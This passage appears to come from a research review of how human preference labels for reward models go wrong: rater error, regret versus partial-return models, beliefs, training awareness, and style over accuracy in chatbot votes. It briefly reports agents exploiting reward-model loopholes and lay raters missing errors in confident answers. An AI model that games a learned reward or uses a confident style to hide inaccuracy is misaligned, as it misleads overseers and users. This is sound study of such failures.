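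Another possibility is that the clips became too similar to tell apart. That should have produced more ties and lower agreement as the robot improved. For standing, ties instead became steadily rarer. For walking and running, ties were about as common as clear preferences in the last round, so the small differences between clips may have mattered there.

Metcalf and colleagues describe the late rounds as both harder and easier for raters. They list as a main finding that labelling becomes challenging as the robot approaches the target behaviour, but later suggest that choosing becomes easier because one clip in a pair is more often clearly better. Both could be true of different pairs. A robot that falls is easy to compare with one that stays up, which raises average agreement. Two competent strides are harder to rank, and a nearly trained robot has most to learn from such pairs. Checking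 this would require match rates broken down by the difference in reward between the two clips, which the paper does not give.

Training only on pairs with high agreement did not help. An experiment with the first-round labels compared training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest and 100 chosen at random. For walking, the returns were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively. Random selection also gave the highest return for standing, and for running it was statistically tied with high agreement. The model may learn less from pairs that everyone finds easy. The experiment used only the first round, when the crowd was still ahead, so it does not show whether a shared bias caused the later gap.

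The end of labelling may also have contributed to the gap, which opened when labelling stopped and the reward model could no longer learn from the robot's new behaviour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained new agents on finished reward models. In three of nine games, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. New labels would have corrected such behaviour. But Metcalf and colleagues stopped the synthetic labels at the same step, and those robots kept improving. Ending the labelling therefore cannot alone explain the gap, though it may have exposed flaws that the crowd's labels had left in the reward model.

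The study provides little evidence about expertise because it had no expert group, and the platform's anonymity rules meant the researchers knew nothing about the raters' backgrounds.

### Patterns in earlier human labels

Christiano and colleagues also compared human with synthetic labels. On seven of eight simulated robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On the eighth, which used a robot called Ant, human labels did significantly better, apparently because raters were told to prefer an upright robot. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels.

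These results describe trained agents, so they do not show how often the labels were wrong. Each result from human labels also came from a single training run, and one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robot tasks. The team suggests human error, inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven working pace as possible reasons for the shortfall in Atari, but did not test them separately.

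Ibarz and colleagues had contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compare clips from nine Atari games. Human labels clearly did worse than synthetic ones in three games and better in one. The raters' observed mistake rates were between 5% and 10%. When the researchers randomly flipped synthetic labels at those rates, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

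Other departures had a clear direction:

- In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not. The agent became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout, they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points. The agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart.
- They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Instead of encouraging exploration, this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

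This is better evidence of a pattern than any overall error rate, though each human condition again had only one run. The raters' emphasis on hitting the ball may have come partly from the researchers rather than from poor judgement. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout begin with hitting the ball, and Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their raters in the same way, to judge only visible outcomes.

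The raters also missed small differences. In Q*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, the reward model trained on their labels did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over longer stretches of play, the model's scores still agreed well with the game's, so this error hardly mattered and did less damage than pursuing a different goal.

### The error rate of 12% to 37%

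In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) gave most of their simulated raters error rates between 15% and 40%. They justified this with a range of 12% to 37% for human raters, which they attribute to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019).

The original figures come from Atari games, not robots. Brown and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of recordings from eight games, with 12 recordings per game, and asked which player did better. They collected six labels per pair and took the majority, dropping pairs that had no majority or a majority for "not sure". The majority label disagreed with the game's score on 12% of pairs in Breakout, 37% in Beam Rider and 41% in Enduro. The quoted range leaves out Enduro, which had the highest error rate.

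The 37% error rate also describes majority votes, whereas Chhan and colleagues applied it to individuals. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, each worker would have to be wrong about 45% of the time for a majority of six to be wrong 37% of the time. So either the workers were close to guessing, or their errors clustered on particular pairs. The paper does not identify the pairs they got wrong. Brown and colleagues treat the labels as a worst case, since some workers may have clicked at random. The samples are also small. Enduro had 58 usable pairs, and even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the majority's accuracy would run from 46% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

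The error rate alone did not determine how well the trained agents played. In Beam Rider, the agent trained on crowd labels scored 3,457, slightly more than the 3,336 it reached with correct labels. In Enduro, the agent scored 0.03 with crowd labels and 587 with correct ones. A four-percentage-point difference in error is unlikely to explain such different outcomes. Enduro may be a more fragile game, or the errors in its labels may have followed a more harmful pattern.

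*B-Pref* simulates raters with programs that are not based on measurements of people. Each program departs from a perfect labeller in one way: one declares ties, one skips pairs, one flips 10% of labels, one chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and one gives later steps in a clip more weight. The last gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so a step ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the final one.

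The designers acknowledge that perhaps none of these exactly matches real human behaviour, but researchers still use them widely. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) applies all five types to alter 16% or 28% of labels, and *TREND* (2025) flips 20%, 30% or 40% at random. Ibarz and colleagues' raters penalised a death that the score ignores, which none of these programs does.

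### Do errors depend on what is in the clips?

In *DAPPER* (2025), five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot and then decided which of two other robots came closer to it in body height and tilt. They judged 105 pairs and could answer "can't decide".

Participants chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time on the most similar pairs. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. They made no errors once the difference between the two robots passed 0.3 on the study's scale, and they always reached a decision once it passed 0.4. For example, the difference between a robot that matched the reference exactly and one that was 16 centimetres too tall and tilted by 4 degrees would be 0.42.

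Errors therefore did depend on the clips, but in a way that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. When clips were similar, people were unsure and sometimes wrong, but never wrong more often than right. By contrast, some of Li and colleagues' simulated raters mislabel every such pair. Some of the errors that *DAPPER* counted may not be real, because the answer key gave height and tilt equal weight, while participants could weigh them as they liked. The reference video also removed any doubt about the goal, whereas the raters in the Atari games went wrong about it.

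*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that raters sometimes departed from the reward in the same way. Five volunteers compared robot clips in an interface that displayed each clip's total reward as a guide for when they were unsure. In some comparisons, most of them still picked the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring robot looked clumsy or indirect. The paper gives an example but does not count how often this happened. A count would probably have understated the tendency, since seeing the totals may have swayed raters towards the higher-scoring clip in other comparisons.

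### Most human samples are tiny

Five volunteers is a normal number in this field. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, tested their algorithm on labels from ten people, who each judged 50 pairs on each of two tasks and could not declare a tie. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, had five people compare how human-like the movements of simulated robot hands looked, and collected 1,000 labels in each round of training.

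These samples can be enough to train a robot, but they are too small to measure a bias unless it is very large. If the correlation between one rater's choices is 0.05, as in the earlier sample-size example, ten people with 50 labels each provide about as much information as 145 independent labels. That is enough to reliably detect only a tilt of about 62 to 38 or more. At that correlation, five people never provide more information than 100 independent labels, however many pairs they judge.

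Human labels do not always come from non-experts. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reuses public sets of 100 or 500 labelled pairs for several simulated robot tasks. Domain experts labelled these pairs using specific written criteria, so the labels do not test how well an algorithm handles non-experts' errors.

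## Do raters judge by the rule the algorithm assumes?

The standard algorithm for learning from clips assumes that raters compare only the reward collected within each clip, but raters may also use other criteria. In the main study on this point, people also considered the situation the agent was in when each clip ended. Labels chosen this way can be sensible and still mislead the algorithm, and researchers who check them against the total reward will count them as errors.

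### Partial return and regret

Under the standard rule, raters compare the *partial return* of each clip, which is the sum of the rewards within it:

return(A) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

P(A ≻ B) = σ(return(A) − return(B))

As before, σ is the logistic function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using *regret* instead, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Let V*(s) be the total reward that a perfect agent would collect from situation s until the end of the task. If chance plays no part, then

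regret(A) = V*(start) − [return(A) + V*(end)]

P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

The first term is what a perfect agent would have earned from the start of the clip onward. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to what it could still earn afterwards. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, and any poor decision makes it positive.

Suppose a goal is five steps away and each step costs 1, so V*(start) is −5.

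| Clip | Partial return | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the standard rule predicts that 50% of raters will choose the first clip, while the regret rule predicts σ(4), or 98%.

The two rules can also predict opposite preferences. Suppose the two steps towards the goal cross unavoidable rough ground, where each step has a reward of −2. The clip that heads for the goal now has a partial return of −4, against −2 for walking away, so the standard rule predicts that 88% of raters will prefer walking away. The regrets are still 0 and 4, because anyone who walks away has to come back and cross the rough ground later. A rater who picks the clip that heads for the goal is being sensible, but a synthetic labeller that compares partial returns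 would mark that choice as wrong.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, so it has received no penalty. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Regret then compares V* with the expected result of each action instead of the actual result:

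regret(A) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but positive regret, because the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

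The rules agree if chance plays no part, both clips start from the same situation, and both run to the end of the task. Two chatbot answers to the same question meet these conditions if the conversation ends with the answer. The rules could disagree in a longer conversation, because a clarifying question may be of little use by itself but lead to a better answer later.

### How a sensible label misleads the algorithm

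Suppose raters judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return. To explain the 98% preference in the first example, the algorithm has to score each step towards the goal 2 higher than each step away. Scores of 0 and −2 would fit, and an agent trained on them would walk straight to the goal. Scores of 2 and 0 would also fit, but the agent would then get the highest total by pacing back and forth forever, collecting 2 on every forward step.

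Both sets of scores fit the labels equally well, because adding a constant to every step adds the same amount to both clips. Developers can avoid this problem by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. But many real tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, so their episodes vary in length.

Partial return can also hide information even when raters follow it perfectly. In one of Knox and colleagues' proofs, an agent can either do nothing or take a bet with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The bet is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a rater who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above doing nothing and doing nothing above losing, so no number of these labels reveals whether the agent should bet. A rater who judges decisions will rank a clip of the agent betting, whether it wins or loses, above doing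 nothing if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

Random error would help the algorithm here, because if raters make more mistakes on close comparisons, their error rate shows how far apart the outcomes are. Knox and colleagues prove that, under the regret rule, the labels identify the best behaviour even without such mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited labels on every possible pair and raters who judge by regret.

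### What raters did when they knew the rewards

Knox and colleagues tested which rule people follow by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. Any other move earned −1 on ordinary road or −2 on brick, with 1 added if the square held a coin and 1 subtracted if it held a roadblock.

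The researchers taught participants these rewards before asking for any labels. They described the rewards as dollars that the van gained or lost, and had each participant drive the van through practice maps that introduced one or two rules at a time. Participants then drove twice on the map used in the study and judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Besides choosing a clip, they could answer "same" or "can't tell".

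The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed participants who scored poorly on a test of the rules. They also removed anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This exclusion probably favoured neither rule, since a collision is very bad under both. The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. Its average cross-entropy loss on labels held back from fitting was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a rule that always predicts 50%. This means that regret gave the choices people made a geometric mean probability of 57%, and partial return gave them 54%. Answers of "same" pull both figures towards 50%, because neither rule can predict a tie. Even allowing for this, regret does not describe these raters very well.

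A second analysis held the difference in partial return constant. Raters tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more between start and end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. If they had only added up rewards, there would have been no correlation.

This is clearer evidence of a pattern than the mismatches in Metcalf and colleagues' robot study, where raters may not have known what the reward function counted. The raters in the van study knew what it counted and still departed from partial return in a consistent direction. They did so even though the researchers had designed the task to make bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to work out.

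Some apparent mistakes in earlier studies may have the same explanation. Ibarz and colleagues' raters penalised the character's death in Montezuma's Revenge, although dying does not reduce the score. But a player who loses a life may earn fewer points later, so the death can add regret even when the partial return is unchanged. The raters may have judged the game correctly, and the algorithm may have been wrong to treat their labels as comparisons of points earned within the clip. Nobody has tested this by refitting those labels with the regret rule.

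For the van, the choice of rule mattered most when labels were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 labels into equal sets, learned a reward function from each set under each rule, and calculated the best driving policy for that reward. With about 36 to 90 labels per set, the regret rule led to near-optimal driving significantly more often than the other rule. With about 18, regret still led to it more often, but the overall difference in performance was not statistically significant. With 180 or more, both rules always produced near-optimal driving, although regret usually scored slightly higher.

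Partial return reached that level only with a second batch of pairs, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without those pairs, it produced driving worse than random moves. In tasks like this one, it also failed badly without a workaround for the added constant.

However, the task suited the regret rule. The map was small and the reward depended on only six known features, so the algorithm could estimate the best possible behaviour fairly easily. To use the rule on a walking robot, an algorithm would have to estimate the best possible walk while it was still learning what counts as good walking.

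### Does it matter what raters think of the agent?

Regret compares each action with perfect behaviour, but a rater may doubt that the agent can behave perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that swerves.

Their *belief-based* rule replaces perfect behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour that the rater expects. Leaving out discounting and a scale factor, it is

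P(A ≻ B) = σ(gain(A) − gain(B)), where gain(A) = Σ [Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)].

Here V_b(s) is the expected reward from situation s if the agent behaves as the rater believes it will. Q_b(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent first takes action a and then behaves that way. If the rater believes the agent is perfect, this becomes the regret rule.

A simulation tested what happens when a labeller is wrong about how often the agent moves at random. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and it made random moves at a fixed rate. A synthetic labeller compared the agent's paths while assuming either the correct rate or a wrong one. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

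| Rate the labeller assumed | Agent's true rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

In this simulation, the correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the fourth, which had a 10% rate, a labeller who assumed perfection did better than one who knew the truth. The effect of a given mistake was hard to predict, because a belief closer to the truth was not always better. For the agent with a 50% rate, assuming 10% did more harm than assuming 0%.

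Dandekar and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on how much a rater's error can reduce the trained agent's expected return. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the next step's reward counts relative to the current one. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 10δ. This holds for small tasks with noiseless labels on single steps.

The driving experiment tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. Besides the people who watched the car drive safely or crash, a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. For example, it might overtake a slow driver in one and stay behind in the other.

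People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers on average than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, assuming no ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the safe one).

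Neither video group differed significantly from the control group, but this is weak evidence that the videos had no effect. With 46 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a delta of about 0.4 or more after correction. The one significant difference was smaller than that, and significant results from small samples tend to overstate the true effect.

The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, without changing their view of this car. To check, the researchers asked which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. The crash group's answers expressed more concern, but someone who has just watched a car crash will probably mention crashing, whatever they expect the car to do in future.

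### What the exclusions do to the driving result

The attention checks removed almost half of the participants. To pass, people had to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light, and report being extremely confident. An attentive person who chose correctly but claimed only moderate confidence would fail. The checks therefore selected for willingness to report extreme confidence as well as for attention.

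Forty-six people passed in the safe group and 50 in each of the others. If the groups began at about the same size, neither video made many more people fail. Removing people at random to equalise the groups shouldn't introduce a bias, but it was unnecessary because the statistical test allows unequal groups. The overall p-value was 0.033, so a different random draw might have changed the conclusion.

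Keeping only the answers given with extreme confidence is a bigger problem, because it could create a difference between the groups even if the videos changed only people's confidence and not their choices. Suppose people in both groups choose the cautious clip in 8 pairs and the fast one in 7. Those who saw the safe video feel extremely confident about 4 cautious choices and 4 fast ones, so half of their remaining answers are cautious. Those who saw the crash video feel extremely confident about 6 cautious choices and 3 fast ones, so two thirds are cautious.

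Dandekar and colleagues expect a less strict analysis to strengthen their result, but they do not report one that includes the less confident answers, which an ordinary training set would usually contain. The experiment makes it plausible that beliefs about an agent affect labels, but it does not show how much they would change a typical training set.

### What if raters know they are training an AI?

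People who label data for a reward model usually know that they are training an AI, and this may affect their choices. The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. This evidence is only indirect for preference labels, because the second player judges a single offer rather than comparing two outputs.

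In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had online participants respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Participants believed that half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told one group that their responses would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. Compared with a control group, this group rejected more offers of $3 or less.

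Participants may have rejected low offers out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. A second experiment therefore added a group whose responses would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected low offers about as often as people training an AI they would meet themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group.

Participants in these experiments lost little money by insisting on fairness. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that an AI was learning from them. The control group did not see it, so some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

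Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports the same shift in five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The shift continued when people played again knowing that their responses would no longer train an AI. The researchers interpret this as habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. If the effect carries over to labelling, a rater's answers could depend on their previous projects.

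These results don't show that people had a considered plan for the AI. Kool suggests in the university's announcement that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by having participants train an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them or other participants later. The researchers attribute this to intuition, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to reject unfair offers would have done the same.

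Knowing about the training may not be enough to change behaviour. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most did not read the information about how this would work. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Because people chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. In a second experiment, detailed information had about the same effect as a brief notice.

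Whether a preference label is biased depends on what the developer wants to know. A rater might enjoy a blunt answer but choose a gentler one because the chatbot will also talk to other people. That label is a biased record of the rater's own taste, but it may be right about how the chatbot should behave. The algorithm receives the same click whether the rater is reporting a taste or judging how the chatbot should behave.

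### Rater error or a wrong model of the rater?

In a *rater error*, the rater makes a mistake by their own standard, for example by misjudging which clip ends closer to the goal. With a *wrong model of the rater*, the rater judges correctly by their own standard, but the algorithm assumes a different one. Both can produce a systematic mismatch between the labels and the known reward. In the rough-ground example, a study would find that raters who judge by regret are wrong 98% of the time if it used partial return as its standard, but only 2% of the time if it used regret.

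The distinction affects what a developer should do. If the algorithm's model of the rater is wrong, the developer can keep the labels and change the formula, as Knox and colleagues did. Dandekar and colleagues cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which even irrational behaviour helped an algorithm infer the reward, as long as the algorithm modelled it correctly. If the rater makes errors, the developer usually needs better labels or a good estimate of when raters go wrong. Another option is to teach raters the rule the algorithm assumes.

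Of the three lines of research, the van study gives the strongest evidence that raters don't judge by the rule the algorithm assumes. Its participants knew the rewards, and a different formula explained the same labels better. The driving and ultimatum experiments suggest further influences that neither formula includes, but the first depends on heavy filtering and the second did not collect preference labels. None of these studies compared experts with non-experts, so they cannot show whether a lack of expertise makes the mismatch worse.

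Knox and colleagues point out that the regret rule assumes people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know less about the task. In chess, for example, the reward is the same on every move until the game ends, so partial return cannot distinguish between two clips from the middle of a game. If one clip shows a player giving up the queen to force checkmate three moves later, an expert will recognise an excellent move, but a beginner who is also trying to judge the decision may see a blunder. The beginner's error is systematic if beginners make it whenever they see a sacrifice. Yet if the agent is too weak to find the checkmate after the sacrifice, the beginner's label may train a better player than the expert's.

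## Do lay raters of chatbot answers favour style over accuracy?

Lay raters comparing two answers about tax or medicine often can't check the content. They may instead judge by confident tone, length, neat formatting, citations or agreement with their own views. Experiments show that lay raters miss many factual errors, and miss more when the tone is confident. The evidence that the other cues mislead them is weaker, because most have small measured effects on public votes and voters may be right to value some of them.

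### How much does a factual error cost an answer?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two groups of Prolific workers assess the same 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The other rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

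The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the quality score, holding the other kinds constant.

| Error | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Ignoring the requested format or length | 0.76 |
| Going off topic | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Misstating information from the request | 0.21 |

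A factual error counted against a text less than half as much as ignoring an instruction about format or length. The other four kinds of problem, such as harmful content and poor grammar, had weights of zero, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, too few to measure its effect.

These weights do not measure how much raters care about truth, because raters can't penalise errors they don't notice. The people marking errors also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, with a chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Unreliable marks bias a regression weight towards zero, so the true penalty for a factual error may be higher than 0.35.

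Another result suggests that the true figure may be lower than 0.35. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different request. People marked more factual errors in these answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. If a bad general impression makes people suspect factual errors, some of the 0.35 reflects that impression.

### Does a confident tone hide mistakes?

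In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the answers by giving the language models hidden instructions to write either as a persuasive authority or as someone cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. New groups of Prolific workers marked errors and rated quality as before. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the answers contained, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

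| Tone | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Crowd's rate divided by researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd found fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so their rates are imprecise and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Even if all three tones had the same true error rate, the crowd would still have missed more errors in the assertive answers.

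This error is systematic, and it is the clearest evidence that style can hide inaccuracy from lay raters, partly because the researchers manipulated the tone. However, the workers judged each text separately, so the experiment does not show how often they would pick the less accurate of two answers. The standard is also imperfect because the researchers who supplied it knew what they were looking for.

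When rating overall quality, raters penalised caution much more than they rewarded extra confidence. Assertive answers scored 3.84 on average, ordinary ones 3.75 and cautious ones 2.95. Some of that penalty was reasonable. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. At a penalty of 0.95 points per refusal, this increase would explain about 0.2 of the 0.8-point drop. The instruction also changed the content of some answers. For example, one model's answer to a question about how to make sloe gin disclaimed any knowledge of it and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

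### What do public votes reveal about length and formatting?

Public sites where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots can collect far more data than these experiments. Most voters probably aren't experts in the subject they ask about, but the sites rarely record who they are.

The newest large analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. It extends the style adjustment from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of a similar site called Chatbot Arena. The method, which Huang and colleagues also used in *RSI Arena*, is a Bradley-Terry model with an extra weight γ for each style difference z between answers A and B. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts all features on the same scale. When z rises by 1, A's odds of winning are multiplied by e^γ. The adjusted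 ranking orders the chatbots by their ratings from this model.

For example, the weight for bold text in the full French analysis is about 0.104. Since e^0.104 is 1.11, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text has 11% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.6%.

Suppose a chatbot beats a rival in 55% of votes and always uses one standard deviation more bold text, but is otherwise similar in style. Its lead in the ordinary ratings is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The adjustment attributes 0.10 of that lead to bold text. With the remaining lead of 0.10, the chatbot would be expected to win 52% of votes if both used the same amount of bold text.

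The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with each feature. All the estimates allow for which chatbots wrote the answers.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
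| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer is likely to have headers, lists and bold text, so the estimate for any one feature fitted alone includes the effects of the others. The estimates for individual features are therefore unreliable, but even the largest in the last column raises an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to 54%. That estimate is for how varied the words are within short stretches of text, which is not obviously a matter of style over substance.

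Length was the style feature that most affected votes on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length, enough to raise the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The weights for bold text, headers and lists were only 0.019 to 0.031. A later LMArena analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone. It found a similar weight for length, 0.238, and no weight for tone larger than 0.043 in either direction.

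The lower French figure for length does not mean that voters have stopped caring about length, because the two analyses measured it differently. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference, which is 20 words in both cases. Their full analysis also includes a measure of vocabulary that falls automatically as answers get longer, and this measure probably absorbs part of the effect of length.

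### Are longer and tidier answers simply better?

All of these figures are correlations, and voters may have good reasons for their choices. A longer answer can be more complete, and headings make the relevant part easier to find. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both warn that their adjustments may remove real quality along with bias.

Some patterns in the French data suggest that voters respond to usefulness. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were already long. We would expect this if voters wanted a complete answer and had little use for more text after that. Code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning for programming requests (+13.1%) but lower odds for writing tasks (−6.1%), which also seems consistent with voters preferring useful answers.

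A preference for bold text is harder to justify in this way. Bold text was associated with winning for most kinds of task and in every subject studied, most strongly in politics. In the full analysis, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single question but by only 3.1% when they had asked more than one. This may be because voters rely on visible structure when they know little else about the two chatbots. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

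Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether adjusting their ranking for style brought it closer to the results of tests that do not depend on votes, as it should if the preference for style were pure bias. Across 38 chatbots, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The differences were not statistically significant, so the adjustments may be harmless, but there is no sign that they helped. However, this comparison concerns whole chatbots, and a good chatbot can still win votes with a well-formatted wrong answer.

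Experiments can separate style from content more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their controlled pairs to Prolific workers from the US and UK who had passed the platform's test for AI tasks. Among pairs with a clear majority verdict, these raters chose:

- the longer version 33.7% of the time
- the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time
- the version with more structure, such as a list, about as often as reward models did, which was 89.5% of the time.

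The result for length is the opposite of what the public votes suggest. It rests on only about 90 pairs, but the 95% interval, roughly 24% to 44%, excludes 50%. The rewriting model was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which encourages padding. Voters may therefore like long answers because they usually contain more content, but dislike padding. Jargon shows a similar reversal. In a sample of existing training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People may like technical terms when an expert answer needs them but find them annoying when they are added for effect.

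Raters still preferred structured answers in this test, so the preference does not depend on those answers having better content. It could reflect a real advantage of structure, though, since most people find lists easier to scan.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many disagreements about quality reflect different priorities, such as preferring detail to brevity, rather than mistakes. Seven people compared pairs of answers on particular qualities, such as which was more specific, and also picked an overall winner. On 21 pairs chosen because language-model judges disagreed about them, any two people agreed on 92.8% of the particular comparisons but on only 57.6% of the winners. They mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently.

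This defence is weaker for accuracy. Cao and colleagues also examined 19 language-model judges. When two of these judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of particular comparisons on average, but on only 64% of those about factual accuracy. The human sample was too small for a similar breakdown, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that people also find accuracy hard to judge. A label fairly records raters' preference if they knowingly accept a small error in exchange for a clearer answer, but it is misleading if they don't notice the error, even though clarity is a real merit.

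The data on length and formatting can't distinguish these cases because they don't record which answer was accurate. An experiment could distinguish them by adding an error to one answer in each pair, varying which answer is better formatted, and telling only some raters about the error.

### Do citations impress people?

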